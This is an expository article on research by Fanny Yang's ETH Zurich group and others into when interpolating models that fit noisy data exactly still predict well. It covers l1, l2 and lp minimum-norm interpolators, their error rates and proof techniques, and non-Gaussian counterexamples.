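# Fanny Yang on inductive bias and when models can safely fit noisy data

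## What it means to fit noise exactly, and the question Yang's group asked

Fanny Yang, a computer scientist, leads the Statistical Machine Learning group at ETH Zurich. Between 2021 and 2024 the group published a series of papers on when models that fit every training example exactly, errors included, still predict well. Yang outlined the programme in a March 2022 talk, *Prospects and perils of interpolating models*, at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley. In 2023 Yang, Spencer Frei and Vidya Muthukumar taught a tutorial on the subject, *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models*, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. That year Yang also organized a *Mini-Workshop* on interpolation with Mikhail Belkin and Alexandre Tsybakov at the Oberwolfach mathematics institute in Germany. The group's main finding is that a strong preference for simple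 solutions helps a model recover the signal in its data but also makes it more sensitive to noise. In sparse linear models the error then vanishes only slowly, and in convolutional models small filters can make fitting noise harmful.

### The classical warning and the evidence against it

Frei and colleagues open their tutorial with an example in which someone measures a quantity at 20 points, each time with some random error, and fits a polynomial to the results. A polynomial of degree 2 is too simple to follow the true curve, though the random errors barely affect it. A polynomial of degree 20 can pass through every point, but it swings widely between them. Degree 5 does better than either, and so does degree 20 with regularization, usually a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the curve from passing through every point.

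Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between two sources of error. The true curve is the signal and the random errors are the noise. Statistical bias is the error that would remain after averaging the fitted model over many draws of the noise. Variance is the extra error that the noise causes. Small models tend to have high bias and large models high variance, so the classical advice was to choose a size in between and never to fit the noise perfectly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook as saying that perfect fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all."

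Experiments with neural networks cast doubt on this advice. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that the best image classifiers of the time could fit their training data even when its labels were all random, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recount in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Yet these networks predicted well when trained on real labels. In 2020 Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 15% label noise. Test error rose to a peak near the width at which the networks could first fit all the training labels, then fell again. For the widest networks, training to the end gave a test error no higher than stopping at the best moment.

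The name "double descent" for this curve dates from 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to about three decades earlier and shows it in a linear model as well as in a neural network. The evidence for fitting noise was also mixed from the start. In the 2022 talk, Yang presented the CIFAR-10 result alongside an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, in which large models without regularization did worse on minority groups in the data.

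### Interpolators, norms and inductive bias

Most of the theory concerns linear regression, where one can calculate the error. Each of the n training samples consists of a vector x of d input features and a label y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ. The vector w* is the unknown signal, ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the entries of w*, and ξ is random noise with variance σ². Stacking the samples gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and a vector y of n labels.

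An interpolator is any w that satisfies Xw = y, so it fits every label exactly, including its noise. When d exceeds n, there are generally infinitely many interpolators, and they can make very different predictions on new inputs. The excess error is the expected squared error on a new sample, minus the σ² that no predictor can avoid. If the features are isotropic (uncorrelated and of equal variance, here 1), the excess error equals the squared distance ‖w − w*‖².

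One way to choose among interpolators is to take the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. A norm measures the size of a vector. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The choice of norm can change the solution even with one sample and two features. If the data require 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the minimum l1-norm solution is (1, 0), which uses only the first feature, and the minimum l2-norm solution is (0.8, 0.4), which uses both.

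This is an example of inductive bias, an estimator's preference for solutions with a certain structure. The l1 norm has a strong bias towards sparse vectors, which have few nonzero entries, while the l2 norm has no such preference. Inductive bias is different from statistical bias, which is a component of the error that a well-chosen inductive bias can reduce.

The l2 norm gets special attention in this literature because an ordinary training method keeps it small without an explicit penalty on the norm. Gradient descent on least squares repeatedly changes w by a small multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xw), which is a weighted sum of the rows of X. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of those rows. Any other interpolator differs from the one gradient descent reaches by a nonzero vector v with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to every row of X, and hence to the gradient descent solution,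 so by Pythagoras' theorem adding v makes the solution longer. Gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum l2-norm interpolator, ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared l2 norm, has the same limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Linear regression also has a limited connection to neural networks. Hastie and colleagues explain that the parameters of some very large networks change so little from their random starting values during training that the output is almost linear in them. Gradient descent then behaves much as it does in linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorems do not directly cover this case, which they also consider somewhat unrealistic. The organizers of the Oberwolfach workshop report that participants disagreed about how relevant the existing theory is to deep learning.

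### Two standards for success

"Benign overfitting" and "harmless interpolation" often appear as synonyms, but the distinction is useful. Overfitting is benign if the interpolator's excess error goes to zero as n and d grow. Interpolation is harmless if the error falls at the same rate as with the best regularized or early-stopped version of the method, so that fitting the noise does not slow the improvement.

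An estimator can meet the benign standard and fail the harmless one. For example, an interpolator's error might fall like 1/log n while its regularized counterpart's falls like 1/n. Both errors go to zero, but with a million samples, ignoring constants, the interpolator's is about 0.07 and the regularized estimator's is 0.000001. The minimum l1-norm interpolator has a gap of roughly this kind. Interpolation can also add almost no error to a model that learns very little, as happens with the l2 norm.

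### How the l2 norm treats noise and signal

In her talk, Yang gave a short argument for why extra dimensions make noise easier to absorb. Suppose the labels are pure noise, and take the smallest vector that fits them. If one more feature is added, the old vector with a zero in the new position still fits, so the smallest solution can only stay the same size or shrink. Because there is no signal, the solution's squared size equals its excess error when the features are isotropic.

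Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, show how the shrinkage works with waves as features. If the n inputs are evenly spaced, each low-frequency wave has higher-frequency copies that take the same values at all n points. All d/n waves in such a group fit the data equally well, and the l2 norm is smallest when they share the weight equally. The fitted noise would have total energy σ² with only n waves, but with d waves it has energy σ²·n/d. This reduction is useful, but the signal shrinks too. If the truth is a single wave with coefficient 1, its estimated coefficient is only n/d, and the rest goes to copies that give wrong predictions between the training points. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "bleeding".

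For isotropic Gaussian features, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) give the exact expected error in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. With all d features in use, d at least n + 2, and the unavoidable σ² removed, it is

(1 − n/d)·‖w*‖² + σ²·n/(d − n − 1).

The derivation splits ŵ − w* into two perpendicular parts, whose squared lengths add. One part is the portion of w* outside the span of the n rows of X. Because the rows point in random directions, this part has on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of w*. The other part is the fitted noise, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ, where ξ now collects the noise in all n labels. Its expected squared length is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. When d is much larger than n, XXᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix, so this sum is about n/d. Its exact expected value is n/(d − n − 1).

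The table works out the formula for n = 400 and ‖w*‖ = σ = 1.

| Dimension d | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 4.04 | 4.24 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The total error falls as d grows, which is the second descent of the double descent curve, but only towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. At d = 20,000 the noise adds almost no error, but the model captures almost none of the signal. More data does not help if d grows in proportion, because the formula then stays nearly constant. Yang calls this a "deadlock" in her slides. Cleaner labels do not help either. In simulations for *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) used n = 400, d = 20,000 and a signal in a single coordinate, and the error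 of the minimum l2-norm interpolator was about the same at every noise level they tried.

Noise does not explain this failure. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that fitting noise adds error of order σ²·n/d to every interpolator, even an ideal one built with knowledge of w*. At d = 20,000, the l2 interpolator is already close to that minimum. Ridge regularization helps little, because the ridge solution is also a weighted sum of the rows of X and so misses the same part of the signal. No penalty can bring its expected error below 0.98. Hastie and colleagues show that well-tuned ridge regression does beat interpolation for isotropic features, and the difference is large near d = n. At d = 20,000 it is at most about 0.02, so interpolation is nearly harmless compared with ridge, even though the model is useless.

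### When the l2 norm succeeds

The picture changes if some directions in the data have much more variance than others. Bartlett and colleagues characterize the cases in which minimum l2-norm interpolation is benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. Leaving out the k strongest directions, they define two measures of how many directions effectively remain:

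- r_k is the sum of the remaining variances divided by the largest of them.
- R_k is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances.

They then take k* to be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n, which separates the strong directions from the weak ones. In their definition, overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero. This means the total variance must be small relative to n, there must be few strong directions, and there must be far more weak directions than samples so that the fitted noise can spread over them. Isotropic features have plenty of directions for the noise to spread over, but their total variance is too large because r₀ equals d, which is larger than n.

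A small change to the worked example shows how much this matters. The values n = 400, d = 20,000 and σ = 1 stay the same, but one direction now has variance 1 and carries the whole signal with a coefficient of 1, while the variance of the other 19,999 directions falls to 0.001. Then r₀ is about 21, well below 400, and there is only one strong direction. The weak features together act much like a ridge penalty of size 20 on the strong one, which shrinks its coefficient only from 1 to about 400/420, or 0.95. The noise spreads over the weak features, where it has little effect on predictions. The excess error is roughly 0.025 instead of 1.00, although the model still fits every noisy label. Hastie and colleagues find that in a related model, with the signal in the strong directions, the best ridge penalty at high overparameterization is zero.

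It is less clear how common such data are. Bartlett and colleagues find that if the input distribution stays fixed in infinitely many dimensions, the variances must decay at almost exactly one rate. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^α·log^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 qualify. Many more patterns qualify when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, including rapidly decaying variances plus a little isotropic noise.

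In all of these cases, though, the favoured directions must be set before training, and the signal must lie largely within them. The data are then effectively low-dimensional, however many features they have. Wang and colleagues see this as the gap in the theory, because it does not explain why an interpolator should predict well on inputs that vary in many directions.

For such inputs, no estimator can do well unless the signal has some structure to exploit. The simplest is sparsity, where only a few of the d features matter but nobody knows in advance which ones. Unlike the l2 norm, the l1 norm makes use of sparsity. Without noise, minimising it can recover a sufficiently sparse signal exactly from far fewer samples than features, but researchers had long known that it is sensitive to noise. Yang's group therefore asked whether a model fitted with a norm that favours the right structure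 can learn the signal and still tolerate the noise it has to fit.

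## Minimum l1-norm interpolation: the error vanishes, but slowly

Chen, Donoho and Saunders described the minimum l1-norm interpolator in 1998, long before the debate about overfitting. They called it basis pursuit and proposed it as a way to represent a signal with few components. Unlike the minimum l2-norm interpolator, it has no closed formula, but it is the solution of a linear program, which computers solve routinely even with many thousands of features.

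### Exact recovery without noise

Suppose first that the labels contain no noise and that only s of the d entries of w* are nonzero. Every other interpolator equals w* + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Adding v can lower the l1 norm on the s positions where w* is nonzero by at most the l1 norm of v on those positions. It raises the l1 norm on the remaining positions by the full l1 norm of v there, because w* is zero on them. Basis pursuit therefore returns w* if every such v has more than half of its l1 norm outside the s positions.

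With random features this is very likely. In the earlier example, n = 400, d = 20,000 and the signal has size 1 in a single coordinate. If that coordinate is lowered by one unit, the other columns of X must together reproduce the first column, whose squared length is about 400, to still fit the data. The largest inner product between the first column and any other is about 85. The absolute values of the other entries must therefore sum to at least 400/85, or about 4.7, so the exchange always raises the l1 norm. The same kind of exchange can lower the l2 norm, because small entries add very little once they are squared.

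### A conjecture and its refutation

For noisy data, earlier results left a gap between the upper and lower bounds on the error. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, proved that the excess error of basis pursuit is at most a constant times σ² for sufficiently sparse signals. Their bound holds even if an adversary who knows the features chooses the noise, and against such an adversary no method can achieve a better order. For ordinary independent noise, however, the best known lower bound was smaller, of order σ²/log(d/n), which Muthukumar and colleagues had proved for the case with no signal.

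Chinot and colleagues conjectured that the logarithm can be removed and that the error stays at order σ². Overfitting would then never be benign for basis pursuit on isotropic features. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also did not expect the error to vanish for isotropic features and a nonzero signal. They proved that it vanishes when a large block of "junk" features absorbs the noise, but this required d to grow faster than exponentially in n. For isotropic features, their bound was no better than the error of always predicting zero.

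Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They assume isotropic Gaussian features and independent Gaussian noise, and they require that

- w* has at most c₁·n/log(d/n)⁵ nonzero entries, and
- d lies between c₂·n·log²n and exp(c₃·n^(1/5)).

Then, with probability approaching 1 as n grows,

| ‖ŵ − w*‖² − σ²/log(d/n) | ≤ c₄·σ²/log(d/n)^(3/2).

The constants c₁ to c₄ do not depend on n, d, σ or w*. The bound gives the exact leading term, including its constant factor of 1. It does not depend on the size of the signal, which is consistent with the fact that sparse signals can be recovered exactly when there is no noise. If d = n², for example, the error is about σ²/log n, which goes to zero as n grows. This was the first proof that a minimum-norm interpolator can overfit benignly on isotropic features.

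Some limits on d are unavoidable. If d grows only in proportion to n, every interpolator has a noise error that does not vanish. If d grows exponentially in n, there are too many candidate features for any estimator to reliably find the right ones. The theorem's limits are tighter than this, though, and its constants are unspecified. If c₂ and c₃ were both 1, the theorem would allow no value of d for a few hundred or a few thousand samples, and would begin to apply only at nearly 4 million. It is best read as an asymptotic result, and the evidence that its formula works for n = 400 comes from simulations.

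### Benign but not harmless

With n = 400, d = 20,000 and σ = 1, the formula gives an error of 1/log(50), or about 0.26, against 1.00 for the l2 interpolator. The l1 error falls slowly from there, because halving it requires squaring the ratio d/n. That means raising d from 20,000 to 1,000,000, and halving the error again would take 2.5 billion features.

The natural comparison is the LASSO, which minimizes the squared training error plus a penalty λ·‖w‖₁ and approaches basis pursuit as λ shrinks to zero. With a well-chosen λ, the LASSO does not fit the noise, and its error is of order σ²·s·log(d/s)/n. This is essentially the minimax rate, the fastest at which any estimator's worst-case error can fall. For the single-coordinate signal, it comes to log(20,000)/400, or about 0.025 up to a constant factor, roughly a tenth of the error of basis pursuit. The ratio grows with more data. At n =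 10,000 and d = n², the LASSO's error is about 0.002 and that of basis pursuit about 0.11. Basis pursuit overfits benignly, since its error still vanishes, but fitting the noise makes that error much larger than the LASSO's.

More samples can even increase the error of basis pursuit. If n doubles to 800 while d stays at 20,000, the LASSO's error roughly halves, but the error given by the formula for basis pursuit rises from 0.26 to 0.31, because it has to fit more noisy labels with the same number of features.

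Chinot and colleagues make a case for interpolation. Basis pursuit has no penalty to tune and adapts to the size of the noise. Its error under adversarial noise is of the best possible order, whereas the LASSO achieves this only if λ is small enough. The LASSO's advantage depends on well-behaved noise that is independent of the features, which the theorem by Wang and colleagues also assumes.

### Why fitting noise costs so much

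Basis pursuit has a solution with at most n nonzero coefficients. If a solution had more, the corresponding columns of X would be linearly dependent, since each has only n entries. One could then shift weight among them, without changing the fit or raising the l1 norm, until one of the coefficients reached zero. In the example, this solution fits all the noise with at most 400 of the 20,000 coordinates, while the l2 interpolator spreads the noise over all 20,000, which adds only 0.02 to its error.

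A lower bound on the error from this concentration follows from the smallest l1 norm that fits pure noise, which is about σ·√(n/(2·log(d/n))). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector with at most n nonzero entries has a squared l2 norm of at least its squared l1 norm divided by n. Here that lower bound is σ²/(2·log(d/n)), half of the error in the theorem. The bound would be exact if all n entries had the same size, but they are very uneven, which accounts for the other factor of two.

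The logarithm arises because extra features help only if they happen to line up with the noise. Roughly, basis pursuit uses the n best-aligned features out of d, and the alignments follow a bell curve. With 50 features per sample, the top 2% have alignments beyond about 2.3 standard deviations. With 2,500 features per sample, the top 0.04% have alignments beyond about 3.5. Fifty times as many features therefore improve the alignment only modestly.

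Wang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between structural bias and sensitivity to noise. Interpolation itself does not require this trade-off. Muthukumar and colleagues had already built a hybrid interpolator that first estimates the sparse signal and then fits the residual using the l2 norm. Its error also vanishes when d grows like n raised to a power greater than 1, but it does not minimize any single norm and its solution is not sparse.

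### How the proof works

The proof by Wang and colleagues starts by locating ŵ. Let M be the smallest l1 norm of any vector that fits the noise alone. Adding such a vector to w* gives an interpolator, so the l1 norm of ŵ is at most ‖w*‖₁ + M. Because w* has only s nonzero entries, it follows that

‖ŵ − w*‖₁ ≤ 2·√s·‖ŵ − w*‖₂ + M.

They bound the first term using the older result they set out to improve, namely that ‖ŵ − w*‖₂ is at most a constant times σ. When w* is sparse enough, the first term is negligible, and the l1 distance between ŵ and w* is at most B, which is only slightly larger than M.

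They then bound the error of every interpolator within that distance, instead of studying ŵ directly. If w now stands for an interpolator's difference from w*, this means finding the largest and smallest values of ‖w‖² subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ B and Xw = ξ. The error of ŵ must lie between these two values.

Both problems involve a random matrix with n·d entries, which makes them hard to analyse. The Gaussian minimax theorem, which Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s, compares them with much simpler problems that involve only one vector h of d independent standard Gaussian entries. The n equations Xw = ξ become a single inequality,

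⟨w, h⟩² ≥ n·(σ² + ‖w‖²),

up to a factor that approaches 1. A bound that holds with high probability for the simpler problem also holds with high probability for the original one.

At this point Koehler and colleagues had used Hölder's inequality, by which ⟨w, h⟩ is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest entry of h in absolute value. The square of that entry is about 2·log d, and B² is about σ²·n/(2·log(d/n)). Substituting both gives

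‖w‖² ≤ σ²·log(d)/log(d/n) − σ² = σ²·log(n)/log(d/n).

In the example this is about 1.5, which is worse than predicting zero. If d = n², the bound equals σ² for every n. Hölder's inequality is exact only for a vector with all its weight on one coordinate, and that vector's l2 norm would be far too large to satisfy the constraint. The step treats the l1 norm, the l2 norm and the alignment with h as if they could vary independently.

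Wang and colleagues track how the three quantities are related. For each ratio of l2 to l1 norm, they find the vector that aligns best with h. These vectors form a one-parameter path, and the optimal solutions of the simpler problems always lie on it after rescaling, which reduces the d-dimensional problem to one dimension. The vectors at the main points along the path come from keeping some number of the largest entries of h, subtracting a constant from their absolute values, and setting the rest to zero. The constraints leave only a short stretch of the path, where about n entries are nonzero. At both ends of this stretch, the squared l2 norm is σ²/log(d/n) to leading order.

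The argument requires a very precise bound on M. If the bound were too large by a fixed percentage, however small, the same analysis would give only an error of order σ². Wang and colleagues leave open whether the problem requires this precision or only their method does.

Kur and Pathak (2026) have since confirmed the rate in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, with a second, geometric proof that avoids the Gaussian minimax theorem. They consider the polytope in n-dimensional space whose 2d corners are the d columns of X and their negatives. The l1 norm needed to fit the noise ξ is the factor by which one must enlarge this polytope until its surface reaches ξ. At that size, ξ lies on a face with n corners, and the nonzero entries of the solution are the weights on those corners.

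The rate then follows from two estimates. With σ = 1, the enlargement factor is about √(n/(2·log(d/n))). The weights sum to 1 before enlargement, and at a typical point of such a face their squares sum to about 2/n, twice the value for equal weights. Multiplying 2/n by the square of the enlargement factor gives 1/log(d/n). The difficult part is showing that the face and the point determined by the noise are typical.

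Kur and Pathak also obtain the next term in the expansion. With L = log(d/n), the error is 1/L + log(L)/(2L²), plus a remainder of order 1/L². For d/n = 50, the two terms add up to about 0.30, compared with 0.26 from the leading term alone.

### Does the result depend on Gaussian features?

Both proofs rely on Gaussian features. To test whether the result does too, Wang and colleagues ran simulations with n = 400, σ = 1, a signal in one coordinate and a range of dimensions, averaging over 20 runs. They drew the features from a normal distribution, a log-normal distribution (skewed, with a long tail) and a Rademacher distribution (plus or minus 1 with equal probability). In all three cases the error closely followed 1/log(d/n), and they conjectured that the theorem extends to a broader class of distributions.

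A September 2026 counterexample limits how far such an extension can go. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) considers a first feature equal to plus or minus 1 and many weaker features equal to plus or minus some number below 1, all independent. The signal is zero. Most noise values have the same magnitude, close to σ, with a random sign, but each has a 1/n chance of being larger by a factor of 1 + √(log n). If d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, then with probability at least 1/5 the excess error of basis pursuit is at least σ²·log(n)/9, which grows with more data instead of vanishing.

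The failure comes from how the weak features fit the noise. There are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns across n samples, and with so many features, every pattern almost certainly occurs. The l1 norm needed to fit a set of residuals with the weak features is then proportional to the largest residual, so basis pursuit sets the first feature's coefficient to minimize the largest residual. With Gaussian features, the required norm would depend on the root mean square of the residuals, and one unusual value would hardly matter.

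Suppose n = 400 and σ = 1, with one noise value of about 3.4 and all the others plus or minus 1. After adjusting for the sign of the first feature, the coefficient that minimizes the largest residual lies midway between the extremes, at about 1.2 (or −1.2 if the outlier is negative). The correct value is 0, so this coefficient alone adds an error of about 1.5. A least-squares fit would average over the 400 samples and give a coefficient close to 0.

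The counterexample is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which requires Gaussian features and noise and a d far below 2ⁿ. It is also consistent with the simulations, since for n = 400 it needs more than 10¹²³ features. But Barzilai and Shamir note that overfitting is benign for Gaussian inputs with the same variances even with that many features, so the number of features is not the whole explanation. They conclude that the positive l1 results rely crucially on Gaussian features. Their example establishes this when d is exponential in n, but leaves open smaller cases such as d = n².

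An earlier bound by Chinot and colleagues suggests that moderate dimensions are safer. For a broad class of non-Gaussian features, it adds √(log(d/n)) times the largest noise value to the length of the noise vector, ‖ξ‖₂. With Gaussian noise, n = 400 and d = 20,000, the added term is about 6, compared with a length of 20. It dominates only when log d is comparable to n, as in the counterexample. The bound is still of order σ², so it cannot show that the error vanishes.

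No proof yet shows that basis pursuit's rate of σ²/log(d/n) extends beyond Gaussian features, and the evidence for this still comes from simulations. Kur and Pathak explain that their argument needs a sharp form of a theorem about random projections that holds only for rotationally symmetric distributions such as the Gaussian. For other features with similarly light tails, their method gives only an error bound of constant order. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) covers non-Gaussian features, but only for lq norms with q > 1.

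## Norms between l1 and l2: a moderate bias gives faster rates

The l1 norm recovers a sparse signal but is sensitive to noise, while the l2 norm absorbs noise but loses the signal. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), including Yang, proved that a norm between the two can do better than either. With the right norm, the interpolator's error falls almost as fast as 1/n, compared with only 1/log(d/n) for the l1 norm. With the l2 norm, the error does not fall at all.

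### How the lp norms divide the weight

For any p of at least 1, the lp norm of w is (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p). Each p has a dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.1, q rises from 2 to 3 to 11, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The dual exponent q determines how unevenly the minimum lp-norm interpolator spreads its weight. With a single sample, each coefficient is proportional to the size of its feature raised to the power q − 1. In the earlier example with the constraint 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the features have sizes 2 and 1. For p = 1.5, the coefficients are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives the solution (0.89, 0.22). For p = 1.1, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, which gives (0.9995, 0.001). The second feature keeps some weight in both cases, while the l1 solution (1, 0) gives it none.

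### The two sources of error

The regression theorem assumes isotropic Gaussian features, Gaussian noise of fixed variance and a signal of size 1 in a single coordinate. For p between 1 and 2, and up to factors that depend on p and σ, the excess error is the larger of

d^(2p−2)/n^p and σ²·n/d.

The first term is the error from lost signal and the second is the error from fitted noise. For any fixed p, the upper and lower bounds have the same order once n and d are large enough.

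A short calculation based on the proof shows where the first term comes from. Suppose the interpolator lowers the signal's coefficient from 1 to 1 − ν. The other features must then fit residuals of variance σ² + ν² instead of σ². The lp norm they need for this is about √(n·(σ² + ν²)) divided by √q·d^(1/q), the typical lq norm of d Gaussian values. The interpolator therefore approximately minimizes

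(1 − ν)^p + A·(σ² + ν²)^(p/2), where A = (n/(q·d^(2/q)))^(p/2).

For small ν, lowering the coefficient has a benefit proportional to ν and a drawback proportional to A·ν². The best choice is ν = σ^(2−p)/A. Its square, σ^(4−2p)·q^p·d^(2p−2)/n^p, is the first term with its factors included.

This also explains why the theorem requires d to stay below about n^(q/2). Beyond that point A is less than 1, so using the other features to fit both the signal and the noise gives a smaller norm. For p = 1.1 the limit is about n^5.5. For p = 2 it is n, which every problem with more features than samples exceeds.

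The second term depends on how evenly the other features share the noise. With the l2 norm, it is of order σ²·n/d, which is unavoidable. Smaller p concentrates the noise on fewer features. In the same approximation, with d very large, this concentration multiplies σ²·n/d by about 1.2 for p = 1.5, by 4.2 for p = 1.2 and by 70 for p = 1.1. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in a paper subtitled *The Role of 2-Uniform Convexity*, later proved upper and lower bounds for Gaussian features in which this factor grows exponentially in 1/(p − 1).

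Lowering p therefore reduces the loss of signal but increases the error from noise. Donhauser and colleagues call this a new kind of bias-variance trade-off, in which the strength of the inductive bias takes the place of model size.

### How fast the error falls

If d = n^β, the error falls as n raised to the larger of β(2p − 2) − p and 1 − β, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives this exponent for several norms.

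| p | d = n^1.5 | d = n^1.75 | d = n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | logarithmic | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| 1.05 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.7 |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1.3 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| 2 | no decay | no decay | no decay |

For p = 1.1 and d = n^1.5, the error comes mainly from fitted noise, so adding features reduces it. At d = n^1.75, fitted noise and lost signal contribute equally to the error. Beyond that, lost signal dominates, and adding features increases the error.

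The best rates come from letting p approach 1 slowly as the data grow. With d = n² and p = 1 + κ/log log d, where κ is a constant, the error is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the minimax rate of σ²·log(d)/n, so interpolation is close to harmless as well as benign. No interpolator could achieve this rate with many fewer features, because the unavoidable noise error of σ²·n/d exceeds the minimax rate unless d is at least about n²/log d.

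Interpolation may also be harmless in a narrower sense, compared with lp-regularized estimators that use the same p. When lost signal dominates the error, Donhauser and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that the best regularized estimator has the same rate as the interpolator, because a penalty would shrink the signal's coefficient further.

The exponents alone are a poor guide to the error at moderate sample sizes, where the factors that depend on p also matter. Take n = 10,000, d = 10 million and σ = 1, so that d = n^1.75. The approximation above gives an error of about 0.075 for p = 1.1, nearly all of it from noise, and about 0.034 for p = 1.2, nearly all of it from lost signal. So p = 1.2 has the lower error despite its worse exponent. The formula for basis pursuit gives 0.14. For the smaller example with n = 400 and d = 20,000, the approximation gives about 0.2 for p = 1.2, modestly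 better than the 0.26 for basis pursuit.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only when p exceeds 1 + κ/log log d, and the constant κ is unspecified. For d = 10 million, log log d is about 2.8, so a κ above 2.8 would exclude every p below 2. The restriction comes from the proof, which requires the lq norm of a Gaussian vector to stay very close to its average. Donhauser and colleagues say they could relax the restriction, but their upper and lower bounds would then no longer match.

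The best p for a given n and d remains unknown. When d grows more slowly than n², the upper bound at the smallest p the theorem allows matches the lower bound for all interpolators, up to logarithmic factors. When d grows faster, the upper bound is still falling as p reaches that smallest value, so the best p may be closer to 1.

Kur and Bizeul show that a small change in p near 1 can greatly change an interpolator's sensitivity to noise. If p = 1 + C/log d, the l1 and lp norms of any vector differ by at most a constant factor. Yet for a suitable C, and d larger than n by at least a fixed power of n, the noise error of the lp interpolator falls like a power of n, while that of basis pursuit falls only logarithmically.

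### Features that are not Gaussian

The 2022 proof, like the one for basis pursuit, relies on the Gaussian minimax theorem. In 2024 Kur, Pedro Abdalla, Bizeul and Yang extended the regression result to sub-Gaussian features, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. Kur and Bizeul then simplified the proof and removed one of its assumptions. Their result requires independent, symmetric features with equal variance and allows p as low as 1 + C/log d.

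Their argument uses the curvature of the norm. A norm is 2-uniformly convex with constant t > 0 if, for all vectors f and g,

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t·‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

This condition requires the midpoint of two different vectors of equal norm to have a clearly smaller norm. The lp norm satisfies it with t of order p − 1. The l1 norm does not satisfy it for any t, because its unit ball has flat faces.

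To see why this helps, let ξ be random noise that is equally likely to take either sign, and let x be a piece of signal that the model has left unexplained. Setting f = ξ + x and g = ξ − x, and averaging over the noise, gives

E‖ξ + x‖² ≥ E‖ξ‖² + t·‖x‖².

Fitting noise plus leftover signal therefore always takes a larger norm than fitting the noise alone, so minimizing the norm favors solutions that assign the signal to the correct features. Gaussian features provide this sensitivity for any norm, because the leftover signal then behaves like extra independent noise. The l1 norm has no such curvature of its own, which is consistent with its failure in the counterexample with two-valued features.

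The extension recovers the lost-signal term up to logarithmic factors. For any fixed p above 1, it also recovers the noise term when d exceeds n by a fixed power of n. But close to p = 1, its bound on the noise error is looser than the one for Gaussian features.

Two papers from autumn 2026 cover non-Gaussian features in a different regime. Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting is benign for every fixed p above 1, but they divide the features into a small set S that carries the signal and a large set N that absorbs the noise. Let s² be the variance of the features in N. For p below 2, their theorem requires n to be much larger than s²·|N|^(2/q)·|S|^(2/p−1) and much smaller than |N|^(2/q). If the features are isotropic, s = 1 and these two conditions contradict each other. The result therefore needs noise-absorbing features with low variance, as in the earlier example where the l2 norm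 succeeds.

Adamczak and colleagues likewise assume that d is at least of order n^(q/2) when the features are isotropic, which is where the 2022 theorem stops applying. Their conditions for benign overfitting then hold only if the signal vanishes, however sparse it is. They attribute this to geometry rather than to their proof. With so many features, they argue, the lp norm needed to fit the data behaves like a multiple of the l2 norm, so it no longer offers an advantage for sparse signals.

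Overfitting can be benign in this regime if the features have unequal variances. For variances that decrease like k^(−α), up to logarithmic factors, the conditions allow α up to 2(p − 1)/p, which is 1 for p = 2 but only 0.18 for p = 1.1. Under these conditions, a stronger bias towards sparsity (smaller p) requires more features and variances that decrease more slowly.

### Classification with flipped labels

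Donhauser and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. The true label is now the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩, and noise flips some labels, for example each with a fixed probability below one half. The maximum lp-margin classifier is the vector w of smallest lp norm for which y_i·⟨w, x_i⟩ is at least 1 for every training sample. It fits every training label, including the flipped ones.

Only the direction of w affects the predicted class, so the error measure is the directional error, which is the squared distance between w* and ŵ after scaling both to length 1. When this error is small, the share of new points that the two vectors classify differently is about the error's square root divided by π.

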